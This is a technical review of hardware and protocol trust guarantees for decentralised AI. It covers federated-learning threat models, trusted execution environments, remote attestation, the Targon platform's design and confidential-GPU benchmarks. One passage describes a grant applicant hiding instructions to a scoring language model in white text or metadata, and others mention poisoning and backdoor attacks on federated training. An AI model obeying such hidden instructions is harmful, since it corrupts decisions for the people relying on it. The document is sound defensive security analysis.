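# Hardware and Protocol Trust Guarantees for Decentralised AI: Insider and Outsider Adversaries

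## Insiders, outsiders and trusted hardware: the basic ideas

Decentralised AI means running or training AI models on machines that belong to many independent owners, such as companies that rent out graphics processors, hospitals that train a model together, volunteers with gaming PCs, or people with phones. This spreads cost and control, but it also worsens an old security problem, because whoever holds a machine can ordinarily read and alter everything it computes.

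Engineers have responded with two kinds of guarantee. A hardware guarantee relies on a processor that shuts its owner out of a protected computation and issues signed evidence of the software running inside it. A protocol guarantee relies on the network's rules, such as requiring several machines to repeat a computation and compare results to detect wrong answers. How useful either guarantee is depends on which adversaries it must withstand. Security researchers list these adversaries, and what each can see and do, in a threat model.

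### Three settings and what they put at risk

The simplest setting is inference, the use of a finished model, on a server that belongs to neither the user nor the model's developer. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks a language model to name a medical condition and gets back a demand for a cryptocurrency deposit in exchange for a cure. That user would want assurance that the reply is the advertised program's output on the prompt as typed, a condition written in the paper as Output = Program(Input). The user would also want the operator, who owns or runs the machine, not to read the prompt or sell it to an insurer. A developer who rents the server also has a stake, because the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, are stored on the operator's hardware.

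In shared training, machines build a model together. The best-studied form is federated learning, in which a coordinating server sends the current model to a set of participants. Each participant trains the model on its own data, which it does not share, and returns an update, the change in the weights. The server averages the updates into a new model and starts the next round. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cross-silo training, among a few organisations that each hold a lot of data, from cross-device training, among very many phones that each hold a little. The paper's example of cross-device training is Google's keyboard. An attacker who controls a company in a small consortium can take part in round after round with plenty of computing power, while one who controls a single phone may take part only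 once.

Raw data can leak even if it stays with the user. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that someone who knows the previous model and one user's update can sometimes work out one of that user's training examples.

The remaining setting is the edge device, such as a phone, car or sensor, which stores a model and runs it locally. The weights need protection from the operator, but the prompt often does not, because the user and the operator are often the same person. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, developers may ship a model to hundreds of millions of devices, and the holder of a partly compromised device can only query the model (black-box access), while the holder of a fully compromised device can read its parameters (white-box access).

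Across the settings, the things to protect are the confidentiality of inputs and weights, the integrity of outputs, and availability. Confidentiality also depends on integrity. Allen and colleagues describe a model environment that someone has programmed to forward prompts to an insurance company, which violates privacy even if the channel to the environment is perfectly encrypted. No processor feature can stop an owner from switching off a machine, so a network has to get availability from having other machines to use.

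### Who counts as an insider

Decentralised AI takes its vocabulary for insiders and outsiders largely from federated learning. Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020), in *Threats to Federated Learning*, count the server and the participants as insiders. Their outsiders are eavesdroppers on the channel between participants and server, and users of the final model once it is deployed as a service. Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, keep this division and add that outsiders mostly try to infer something about the data or the model, while insiders may also try to change how the model behaves. If we extend these terms to decentralised AI as a whole, an insider is any adversary with a legitimate role in the system (a machine's operator, a training participant, an aggregation server, a verifier, a supplier), and an outsider is an adversary without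 one.

Lyu and colleagues write that an inside position "strictly enhances the capability of the adversary" compared with an outside one. A participant can query the finished model like anybody else, and can also send messages that the system will act on. This argument is based on capability rather than measurement, and it fits the server better than the single participant. The server receives every update, but a participant receives only the averaged model, so someone listening on unencrypted links would collect other people's updates that the participant never sees. Encrypting the links, as any serious deployment does, removes that advantage.

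The line between insider and outsider attacks is not always clear. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues classify model poisoning (sending a deliberately harmful update) as an insider attack and jamming as an outsider attack, but they list data poisoning as both, presumably because an outsider can plant bad examples where participants will collect them. They also list attacks built on generative adversarial networks, which learn to imitate other people's data, as outsider attacks, though their text describes an attacker who poses as a benign client. Their classification describes the typical form of each attack, and they warn that an insider may work with outside accomplices.

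Adversaries are also classified by behaviour, separately from whether they are insiders or outsiders. A semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) adversary follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary modifies, replays or removes messages. Distributed-systems researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may deviate from the protocol in any way. The term comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, a puzzle about reaching agreement when some parties act unpredictably through malice or fault. A clever Byzantine participant makes its messages look like honest ones.

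A Sybil attacker is one adversary who controls many accounts. Every defence that gives each account equal weight, whether by majority vote or by averaging, assumes that accounts are hard to get. But in a permissionless network, which anyone with suitable hardware may join without approval, an extra account can cost almost nothing. This is one reason such networks require deposits or proof of hardware.

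Research on insider threats typically assumes that clients and the server are semi-honest, or that only clients are malicious, according to *SMTFL* (2025). *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) does not treat the server as malicious because large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run servers, whereas clients may be anonymous individuals. It also considers a stronger adversary, in which the server colludes with all clients but one. Because the server picks the clients for each round, the colluding parties also know which clients are honest.

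The regulated-server assumption is reasonable for a phone maker's keyboard but of little use in a network of rented machines, where the party that aggregates the updates may be as anonymous as the other participants.

*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Next-Generation Underground Mine Safety* (2025) treats the internal parties as semi-honest, yet allows the aggregator to conspire with some participants to train a model biased in their favour. This is hard to reconcile with the usual meaning of semi-honest, which is that a party follows the protocol.

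### Roles, and how they shift

The table below shows what each role can see and change when network links are encrypted but no special hardware or cryptography protects the computation. The rows on participants and servers follow Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues' lists of what attackers know and the actors described in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*.

| Role | What it can see | What it can change |
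|---|---|---|
| Machine operator | Everything in memory and on disk: prompts, replies, weights | The code, the model, the inputs and the outputs; it can also switch the machine off |
| Training participant | Its own data, and the shared model in the rounds it joins | Its own data and the update it sends |
| Aggregation server | Every update, who sent it, and the shared model in every round | The averaging, the choice of participants, the model each one receives |
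| Verifier | The evidence a machine submits, or the inputs and outputs if it repeats the work | The verdict: it can pass a bad machine or fail a good one |
| Chip vendor | Normally nothing of a running workload; it holds the keys that vouch for its chips | Chip design, microcode, and which chips count as genuine |
| Eavesdropper | Timing, volume and endpoints of traffic | Nothing while it only listens; if it sits in the path, it can delay or drop messages |
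| User | Its own prompts and the replies | Its own inputs, including ones written to mislead the model |

No party in the table is an insider or an outsider for every asset. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) gives the example of a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency holds the scoring rubric and may want to hide it even from the company that supplies the model. The company holds the weights. The applicant should see neither, and so is an outsider to both. But the applicant also writes the document that the model reads, and can hide instructions to the model in white text or file metadata, which makes the applicant an insider for the integrity of the input. A cloud host has full control of the machine but is still an outsider to the weights if hardware isolation holds.

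An outsider can also become an insider. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the adversary at a client or a server is anyone with root access, "either by design or by compromising the device". An intruder who gains root access therefore has the same powers as the administrator. For training on consumer devices, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) expects that some of the thousands of devices will be compromised and that device security offers no apparent way to exclude them.

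*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) models eavesdroppers and insiders as a single adversary, which suits open networks well. The adversary follows the Dolev-Yao model, a standard abstraction in which the attacker controls the network. It can read every message, inject its own, and corrupt a party by obtaining that party's private keys, which turns an outsider into an insider. It can corrupt the server and a fraction γ of all clients, but it cannot break the underlying cryptography.

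A government can also gain an operator's access by legal compulsion, without touching the machine. The post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on trusted hardware, gives the example of national security letters. These are US government demands for records that come with a gag order, so the operator can't tell the customer.

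Because the roles see different things, a system can promise different amounts to each. Differential privacy, the usual way to put a number on such a promise, works by adding calibrated randomness to a computation A. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one user's records, and any set S of possible results, it requires

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A small ε means the result barely depends on whether any one user took part; at ε = 1 and δ = 0, one user's presence can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a system that guarantees privacy at level ε against the server's administrator and at a stricter level ε′ against the analysts who see only finished models. The guarantee might hold only if the adversary watches the server without interfering and controls no more than a fraction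 γ of the clients; the protection weakens against a stronger adversary.

### What a trusted execution environment does

On an ordinary computer, the operating system can inspect any application, and the hypervisor, the software that hosts virtual machines in a cloud, can inspect any operating system running on it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that prevents this by isolating code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The isolated unit may be a single process, as in Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, as in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Most phones already contain a TEE, which protects data such as the template of the owner's face.

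Secure enclaves, as these environments are also known, were long impractical for AI. In 2019 they had little memory and no access to graphics processors. That changed when Nvidia made a confidential mode for its H100 processor generally available in June 2024. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown at under 7% for inference on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero on a 70-billion-parameter one. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute jointly on data that none of them can read, without relying on a chip maker. But PUMA, a leading system of this type, needs roughly five minutes to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model. This difference in speed explains why so many designs for decentralised AI start from hardware.

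Isolation inside the chip does not protect the memory modules, which sit on the circuit board and hold most of the data, so the processor encrypts whatever it writes to memory with a key that stays on the chip. Intel's original SGX also used an integrity tree, a hierarchy of checksums anchored inside the processor, that let the chip detect altered or outdated memory. The guarantee that a value read from memory is the last one written, not an older copy, is called memory freshness. Server processors had to protect terabytes of memory, so their makers replaced this scheme with deterministic encryption (AES-XTS), in which the same data written to the same address always yields the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory traffic cannot read the data but can notice when a value returns to the same address, a trade-off that Intel documents openly.

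A program inside a TEE can also leak data through its running time or its pattern of memory accesses, so careful developers write code whose timing and accesses do not depend on that data.

Isolation is of no use to a remote user who cannot tell what the TEE is isolating. The processor therefore takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software and configuration it loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. The processor or its firmware often builds the measurement as a chain. It starts from a fixed value, then combines the hash so far with each new component c and hashes again, mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ), so the final value depends on every component and on their order.

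A launch measurement records only the starting state, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the running program. It also does not reveal what the program does. To learn that, someone has to connect the measurement to readable source code, ideally through a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the published source and get an identical binary.

### One attestation, step by step

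Remote attestation is a protocol that lets a machine prove to a distant party which hardware and software it is running. *RFC 9334*, an architecture document from the Internet's main standards body, the IETF, defines the usual terms. An Attester produces Evidence about itself, a Verifier appraises it, and a Relying Party acts on the Verifier's results. The Relying Party may also be the Verifier. When a developer wants to place an encrypted model on a rented server, the exchange runs as follows, though details vary by vendor.

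1. The developer, as relying party, picks a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the server. Without one, the operator could record the evidence today, change the software tomorrow and play back the recording.
2. The processor has measured the software while launching the TEE. The program inside now generates a pair of keys, one public and one private, and passes the nonce and a hash of the public key to the attestation component.
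3. That component puts the measurement, the nonce and the key hash into one statement, the quote, and signs it with the chip's attestation key.
4. The developer checks the signature and then follows the certificate chain. One certificate vouches for the attestation key, another vouches for the signer of the first, and the last leads to a key that the chip's manufacturer controls. Together with a secret fixed in the chip at manufacture, that key forms the root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour everything else depends on.
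5. The developer compares the nonce with the one sent in step 1 and the measurement with the expected value, which comes from a list of approved software or from the developer's own build.
6. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the key that unlocks the weights, using the public key named in the quote, and sends it over. Only the program inside that TEE holds the private half.

A user with a prompt would go through the same sequence and, in the last step, send the prompt instead of a key.

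Attestation depends on keeping the attestation key secret. Anyone who extracts the key can use an unprotected machine to sign a quote containing whatever measurement the relying party expects. The manufacturer does not need to extract a key. Allen and colleagues observe that the design does not prevent a chip vendor and a spy agency from jointly issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE. The vendor and agency could then slip the fake TEE into a network, though this would not necessarily let them decrypt the contents of a genuine TEE already running elsewhere.

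In the grant-scoring case, even a genuine attestation quote shows only that the approved model and rubric processed the submission. Bicakci writes that remote attestation "does not certify that the model made a good decision".

### Isolation, software and custody

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a Ritual employee, separates three questions that discussions of trusted hardware tend to conflate: whether the hardware isolates the computation from the rest of the machine, which software is running inside the isolated environment, and who physically holds the machine and whether they have protected it from tampering.

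Isolation, software identity and physical custody are assured by different sources, and each can fail separately. A TEE may isolate a program correctly while the program forwards every prompt to a third party. Even if the server runs exactly the approved software, its owner may be probing the memory bus. Processor vendors supply the isolation and, through attestation, the evidence about software, but they do not establish who has custody of the machine. A standard attestation quote identifies a genuine chip, but it looks the same whether the chip is in a guarded facility or in an attacker's possession.

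In 2025, researchers with cheap equipment and physical access to the server forged quotes that passed verification, undermining the argument that a valid quote implies physical integrity. Allen and colleagues explain that server TEEs aim to stop attackers who control the software, so anyone relying on them must judge the physical setting separately. This is also why cloud providers and chip makers sell confidential computing as a joint product. In place of the cloud provider, a decentralised network would need a custody endorsement, which is a verifiable statement that identifies who physically holds a machine and confirms that it is protected from tampering. These endorsements are still rare.

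A commenter on the Ritual post objected that if one has to trust whoever guards the building, the advice seems to amount to trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The objection has some force, but a TEE still prevents people with administrator rights and no physical access to the hardware from reading the data. In a large data centre this excludes many people, because the administrators are mostly not the people who can reach the machines. A volunteer running a machine at home has both kinds of access, so the TEE offers less protection there.

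Spreading the work over more operators makes wrong results easier to detect but secrets easier to leak. One honest operator is enough to reveal a disagreement when ten run the same computation, but one dishonest operator is enough to leak a secret that all ten hold. Suppose, for illustration, that each operator has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are corrupt, and so can agree on a wrong answer, is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The chance that at least one is corrupt and can leak the secret is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real operators are not independent, particularly if they all rent from the same cloud, so the first figure is far too low.

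The remedy for leaks is to avoid giving any single operator the whole secret, which means returning to multi-party computation and its overhead. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* recommends layering protections, an approach it calls "Privacy in Depth". A multi-party protocol can run inside TEEs, so that an attacker has to defeat both. Or, if a TEE does the averaging in federated learning, participants can send it their updates and keep the raw training examples local, so that a broken TEE exposes only the updates.

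## Design proposals for running AI on strangers' servers

Targon is a cloud platform that rents out computers it does not own. Anyone with suitable hardware can register a machine, and Manifold Labs, the company behind the platform, does not check who the operators are. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) explain how the platform tries to keep those operators away from customers' data. They work at Manifold Labs and Intel, so they have a stake in the design, and they report that the platform is already in production. Their paper argues for the design without attack experiments or performance measurements.

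### How a Targon machine starts

An operator needs a recent Intel Xeon processor with TDX and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) that have a confidential mode, such as the H100 or B200. The operator switches on TDX, installs the virtualisation software and requests a confidential virtual machine from Targon. Targon copies a standard Ubuntu disk image and encrypts the copy with a random key unique to that machine. It adds its own management software and a small program called the attestation agent. It then calculates the TDX measurement that the image should produce at boot, and deposits that value and the disk key with a key broker, a service that releases secrets only to software that meets set conditions. The operator downloads the image but cannot open the disk.

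When the operator starts the virtual machine, the agent runs from the initramfs, a small temporary file system that Linux loads before the main disk. The agent collects the measurement registers, which contain hashes of the firmware, the kernel and the initramfs, and obtains a quote. The broker sends the quote to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verification service, and compares the measurement with the stored value. If both checks succeed, the broker releases the disk key in a form that only this agent in this virtual machine can read. Otherwise the disk stays encrypted and the boot stops.

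The firmware, kernel and initramfs have to run before any key arrives, so the operator can presumably read them. If the operator changes them, the measurement changes and the broker withholds the key.

The broker also records the machine's IP address at the first successful attestation and refuses later requests for that virtual machine from any other address. This should stop an operator from copying the encrypted disk to a second machine or replaying captured messages from elsewhere. It also penalises honest operators, because the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible if the address changes for any reason. An IP address is a weak way to identify hardware, since two machines behind one router normally share a public address, yet this check is the only defence that Patidar and colleagues list against starting a disk on other hardware. They list none against an operator who restores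 an older copy of the disk on the same machine, which could undo software updates made since.

### The 72-minute recheck

Targon repeats the attestation about every 72 minutes, at each block interval of the blockchain that handles its payments. Independent parties called validators run each check. A validator sends a nonce, and software inside the virtual machine uses NVIDIA's attestation tool to get a signed report that the attached GPUs are genuine and in confidential mode. The software puts this report and a description of the machine into the user-data field of a new TDX quote, so that one Intel signature covers the evidence from both chips. The validator rejects any quote without the right nonce and forwards the rest to the broker. The broker has Intel Trust Authority verify the quote, then checks the measurement and the GPU report itself.

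Targon distributes jobs with Kubernetes, a standard program for running software across many computers. If any check fails, the broker marks the machine as offline, and Kubernetes moves its jobs to other machines.

A machine that stops being confidential can keep its jobs for up to 72 minutes if it fails just after a check, or for 36 minutes on average if it fails at a random moment. An operator with access to the plaintext could send out a 70-gigabyte model in under ten minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Removing the machine afterwards prevents further losses but does not recover the model.

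Checking more often would shorten this window, but it would not catch an intruder who exploits a bug in the running software, because the measurement covers only the starting state.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

TDX covers the processor and its memory, but the GPU is a separate device connected by PCIe, the standard link for expansion cards, and an operator can attach equipment to that link. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes two ways to bring an accelerator such as a GPU inside the protected area.

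One approach is native support, in which the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. If the decryption key exists only inside the accelerator, the CPU forwards data it cannot read and needs no TEE. In other designs, such as Targon's, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator, so the system needs two TEEs.

The other way is to bridge a CPU enclave to an accelerator that lacks these features. Hardware rules may let only the enclave's processor cores reach the device, or the designers may treat the whole virtual machine, with the device attached, as the TEE. Either way, the data travels from CPU to accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the approach "not airtight". A customer might accept that in a cloud company's guarded building, but a stranger who owns the server could tap the link and read the weights as they load.

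NVIDIA's recent GPUs support confidential computing natively. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each chip at manufacture, and its verification service compares the GPU's signed report and the CPU's measurement with known good values before anyone releases a secret. The GPU and its driver in the virtual machine then set up an encrypted session. Asad and Grunseid (2026) describe what the session covers on a server with eight B200s in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Data crosses the PCIe link as ciphertext, the commands that start work on the GPU travel over an encrypted channel, and the GPUs encrypt traffic to each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU interconnect.

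Accounts differ on whether data in the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid say it is, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe it as plaintext that stays in the accelerator's private memory. Lee, António and Khan (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, write that TEEs typically leave GPU memory unencrypted. They argue that this is safe because manufacturers stack the memory so tightly that an attacker could hardly extract data without destroying the chip.

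### What Targon assumes about the attacker

Patidar and colleagues assume an adversarial operator who has full physical control of the machine and also controls its operating system, hypervisor and firmware settings. Operators can stop, copy and replay virtual machines; watch, delay or drop network messages; and collude with each other or with outsiders. Operators cannot break standard cryptography, extract keys from the hardware authorities' secure storage or forge attestation signatures.

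The design trusts Intel TDX, NVIDIA's confidential mode and GPU attestation, and Intel Trust Authority to work correctly. It does not trust operators, validators or the network. It does not cover theft of the root signing keys of Intel Trust Authority or NVIDIA, or denial of service such as switching off the power. It also excludes microarchitectural attacks (which exploit the processor's internal workings, such as its caches) and side channels (which leak data through timing, power use or similar traces) when the vendors' own threat models do not cover them.

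The table sets the paper's five security goals beside the conditions they need.

| Goal | Mechanism | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Operators cannot read memory, disks or weights | Memory encryption; disk key released after attestation | The chips' isolation works, and nothing leaks through the excluded side channels |
| Jobs run only in the approved boot state | Comparison of measurements | Nobody can forge a quote, and the broker stores the right values |
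| Jobs run only on genuine chips | Intel and NVIDIA signatures | The signing keys stay secret |
| Disks cannot move to other machines | IP address check | The operator cannot use the same address on another machine |
| Failing machines leave the network | Recheck every 72 minutes | Nobody can forge a quote, and the failure changes the quote |

An operator who could forge quotes would defeat all five, because the broker would release the disk key to an ordinary virtual machine. The operator could sign a fresh quote for each nonce, and the requests would come from the right IP address. The operator would also need a valid GPU report, which a genuine GPU in their possession could presumably supply. The researchers who forged quotes in 2025 had physical access to the server, as Targon's adversary does.

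NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its documentation for confidential virtual machines, lists side channels and physical attacks among the things they do not protect against. NVIDIA has in mind a business that runs another company's model on servers managed by a known platform operator. NVIDIA trusts that operator to launch machines correctly and keep them available, but not to see weights, keys or decrypted memory. Targon uses the same hardware with anonymous operators, so it needs the hardware to resist attacks that NVIDIA excludes.

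Even so, TDX stops operators who have only software tools, and they are probably the majority. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make attacks uneconomic. By that standard, Targon's protection depends on the cost of an attack and the value of the data on the machine, and the paper estimates neither.

### Who controls the keys

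The paper lists the parties that its design trusts and those that it does not, but the key broker is on neither list. Patidar and colleagues sometimes call the broker Intel's and sometimes Targon's, but they describe it as a service that submits quotes to Intel Trust Authority and then makes its own decision. The broker holds every machine's disk key, stores the approved measurements and decides which machines are live. Someone who controlled it could release a disk key to an operator or approve a modified image.

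The validators do little to limit this power. Patidar and colleagues argue that having many validators makes it harder for a single party to manipulate the results. But the validators have no access credentials for Intel Trust Authority and send every quote to the same broker, so they can check that a nonce is right but depend on the broker for everything else.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the service that holds the key to a model's weights. The easiest is the cloud company's own key service, but the cloud company, or anyone who takes over the model owner's cloud account, could change the access rules and decrypt the model. Running the service on the model owner's machine removes that danger, but the owner must then build a secure key store and verify attestation documents correctly. The third option is to run the service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves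 it. This is the hardest to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read guidance from the research organisation RAND as requiring this option for models that need protection from states. They conclude that if anyone except the model owner controls the key service, and only software rules protect it, the owner loses the assurance that confidential computing was meant to give.

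Targon's disk key protects a virtual machine rather than a particular model. A customer could encrypt the weights separately, but would then want to attest the machine directly before releasing the weights' key. Patidar and colleagues leave letting users verify machines themselves to future work, so for now customers rely on Targon to tell them that a machine passed.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* divides the equivalent duties among separate services. One collects evidence from the CPU and GPU, another checks it against reference values from a third, and a broker releases the key only to software that presents a token from a successful check. Different organisations can therefore run different services, but their administrators must still be trusted. NVIDIA's threat model lists a compromised attestation or key-release administrator as something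 confidential computing cannot defend against.

Targon builds the software image and calculates its expected measurement, so a matching quote proves only that the machine runs what Targon built. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a single party in charge of the build could add a hidden way to leak data. They recommend publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, or having specialists compare the finished program with its source. They also warn that if a key service still accepts a withdrawn image with a known flaw, an attacker can start that image, pass attestation without faking anything, and then exploit the flaw to reach the keys.

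### Two designs from 2024

Lee and colleagues wrote their paper for Atoma, a decentralised AI network, and gave users a way to check machines themselves. In their first scheme, a blockchain contract assigns the user a machine, and the user connects to it through attested TLS, a version of the web's standard encryption protocol that ties the connection to an attestation report. Ordinary browsers cannot do this, so the user must run a local application. The user must also report the attestation result to the contract before the computation starts, because a dishonest user could otherwise let the machine do the work and then claim that attestation had failed.

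Lee and colleagues' second scheme needs no special software on the user's side. Each TEE generates a key pair when it joins, and a verification service checks its attestation report and records its public key on the blockchain. Users encrypt requests with that key. Anyone can inspect the record, but revoking a compromised key becomes harder and the blockchain adds delay. In 2024 the verification service they had in mind could not yet verify attestation reports from TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the technologies the network would have needed.

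Because attestation covers only the starting state, they also proposed a fresh container (an isolated software package) for each user session and periodic restarts from a clean state. Unlike Targon's recheck, both limit how long an intruder can stay.

Lee and colleagues thought real attacks on Atoma's users were improbable for three reasons: attacks on TEEs take years of expert work, an attacker cannot choose which user's request arrives at which machine, and users could encrypt their inputs for two different makes of TEE. The cheap attacks of 2025 have weakened the first reason. Random assignment protects a chosen victim's single request, but the protection weakens as the user sends more. If an attacker ran 2% of the machines, a user who sent 100 requests to randomly chosen machines would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of reaching at least one of the attacker's. Double encryption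 does not help either, because the model has to process plaintext somewhere, and the attacker needs to break only the TEE where that happens. Lee and colleagues conceded that hosting private models would give attackers a financial motive, and at that stage they planned to offer only open models.

*Towards Secure and Private AI* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design for Nesa, another decentralised AI company, that splits one model among several operators. A coordinator sends each operator a blank virtual machine, so no secrets are at risk during set-up. After attestation, the coordinator sends the user's data and a fragment of the model over an encrypted channel, giving the heavier fragments to machines with GPU TEEs and the lighter ones to machines with only a CPU TEE. The TEEs pass intermediate results directly to one another. Once the coordinator has the answer, it tells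 the operators to destroy the virtual machines.

Splitting the model limits the damage from one broken TEE to one fragment. The last step is weaker because it relies on the untrusted operator to delete the encrypted memory. An operator who kept a copy could decrypt it if someone later found a flaw in that generation of chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the same concern about stolen copies of encrypted weights.

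### What confidential mode costs

NVIDIA claims on its developer blog that inference in confidential mode reaches up to 98% of normal performance. Its table covers a server with B300 GPUs running a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, at two prompt lengths and seven levels of demand. Throughput, measured in tokens produced per second, fell by between 1.0% and 7.5%. Only two of the fourteen combinations kept at least 98% of normal throughput.

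Several other groups have run comparisons. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai and so have an interest in the results, tested B200s with confidential mode on and off on the same host. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests of a single H100 in Google's cloud for Anonym, part of Mozilla. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zurich, compares an H100 with Intel processors that ran the model without a GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Murcia and IBM, examines a machine that keeps switching between models.

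| Study | Hardware | Workload | Cost relative to normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Inference, 397-billion-parameter model, patched software | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | Inference, 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | About 1.5–3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference, 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
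| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | Steps 11–13% longer; 24% in a low-precision format |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Inference, 7- and 30-billion-parameter models | 15% and 17% less throughput |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Inference | 4–8% less throughput |
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel processors with TDX, no GPU | Inference, Llama 2 models | 6–11% overhead on one processor, 12–24% across two |
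| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Inference with frequent model changes | 31–41% less throughput |

The table shows throughput losses relative to normal mode, so some of its figures are conversions. Wang and colleagues report drops of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the difference by throughput in confidential mode. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that normal mode had 45–70% higher throughput.

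Asad and Grunseid have done most to explain this wide range. They found that arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost full speed, and that the slowdown arises where data or commands cross an encrypted boundary. Each time the CPU launches a piece of work on the GPU, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. In one test with standard serving software, the GPU needed roughly 185 launches to produce the next token for eight simultaneous requests. That added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5, making it about 50% longer. Recording many launches as a single bundle removes most of this delay, and serving more requests at once spreads it across more of them.

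The 34–39% loss comes from a different fault in the serving software. The software copies each token's result back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next token, but confidential mode forces the GPU to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker process, and the loss on a 72-billion-parameter model was then typically around 1% or less. An operator running the wrong software version can therefore lose a third of a GPU's output.

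Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced bandwidth by 10–18%, and software cannot remove this overhead. The effect on performance depends on the workload. With the 229-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token replies and 1.1% for 2,048-token replies, because most of the GPU-to-GPU traffic that slows the work occurs during prompt processing.

Wang and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. The delay before the first token grew by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger, and the larger model reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests. They did no low-level profiling, so the cause is uncertain, though unpatched software could explain the slowdown. They advise operators to reserve 15–25% extra capacity. They ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, so their figures do not describe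 a fully secured machine.

Loading a model is slow in every configuration, because all the weights have to cross the encrypted PCIe link. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second in one test, compared with 51.6 in normal mode, and about 10 in another test. At 3.5 gigabytes per second, 70 gigabytes of weights take 20 seconds to load, instead of less than two in normal mode. The delay matters little for a server that runs one model all day, but it would recur often in a marketplace whose machines change customers frequently. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute most of their performance loss to model loading.

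Splitting a model among several servers is likely to add even more overhead. Confidential mode blocks the technique that lets GPUs in different machines exchange data directly, so the data has to pass through both machines' CPUs and the slow encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid identified this problem but did not measure it, and the other benchmarks here also used only a single machine. Zhang and colleagues' design would need to exchange data between machines for every token.

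## Design proposals for AI on devices the user holds

Edge devices, such as phones, factory sensors and small servers in shops or clinics, can keep data local and run the model when the network fails. But the device's holder has the same physical control as a Targon operator, usually over a cheaper and weaker machine. An outsider can gain that control by stealing the device. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) add in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that such devices often run firmware that goes unpatched for long periods, and that many lack the power for demanding security measures.

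The model's owner fears that the device's holder may copy the weights from storage, or query the model enough times to train a copy from its answers (model extraction). The holder fears that the vendor's software may read the camera or microphone. Anyone who acts on the result has reason to doubt both the holder and the vendor. For example, a clinic that receives heart readings from a patient's home monitor wants to know that the monitor ran the right model on a real signal, because malware on the monitor could send a false but reassuring answer.

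### Secure boot, measured boot and the TPM

A device can prove little about its software unless it controls or records how it starts. With secure boot, code fixed in the chip checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the device stops the startup. An old program with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the device also needs a record of the oldest version it should accept.

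Measured boot records the start-up without blocking anything. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and measurements. The TPM adds each hash to a register using the same kind of chain as a TEE's launch measurement, so software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. The TPM can then sign the register's contents for a remote verifier.

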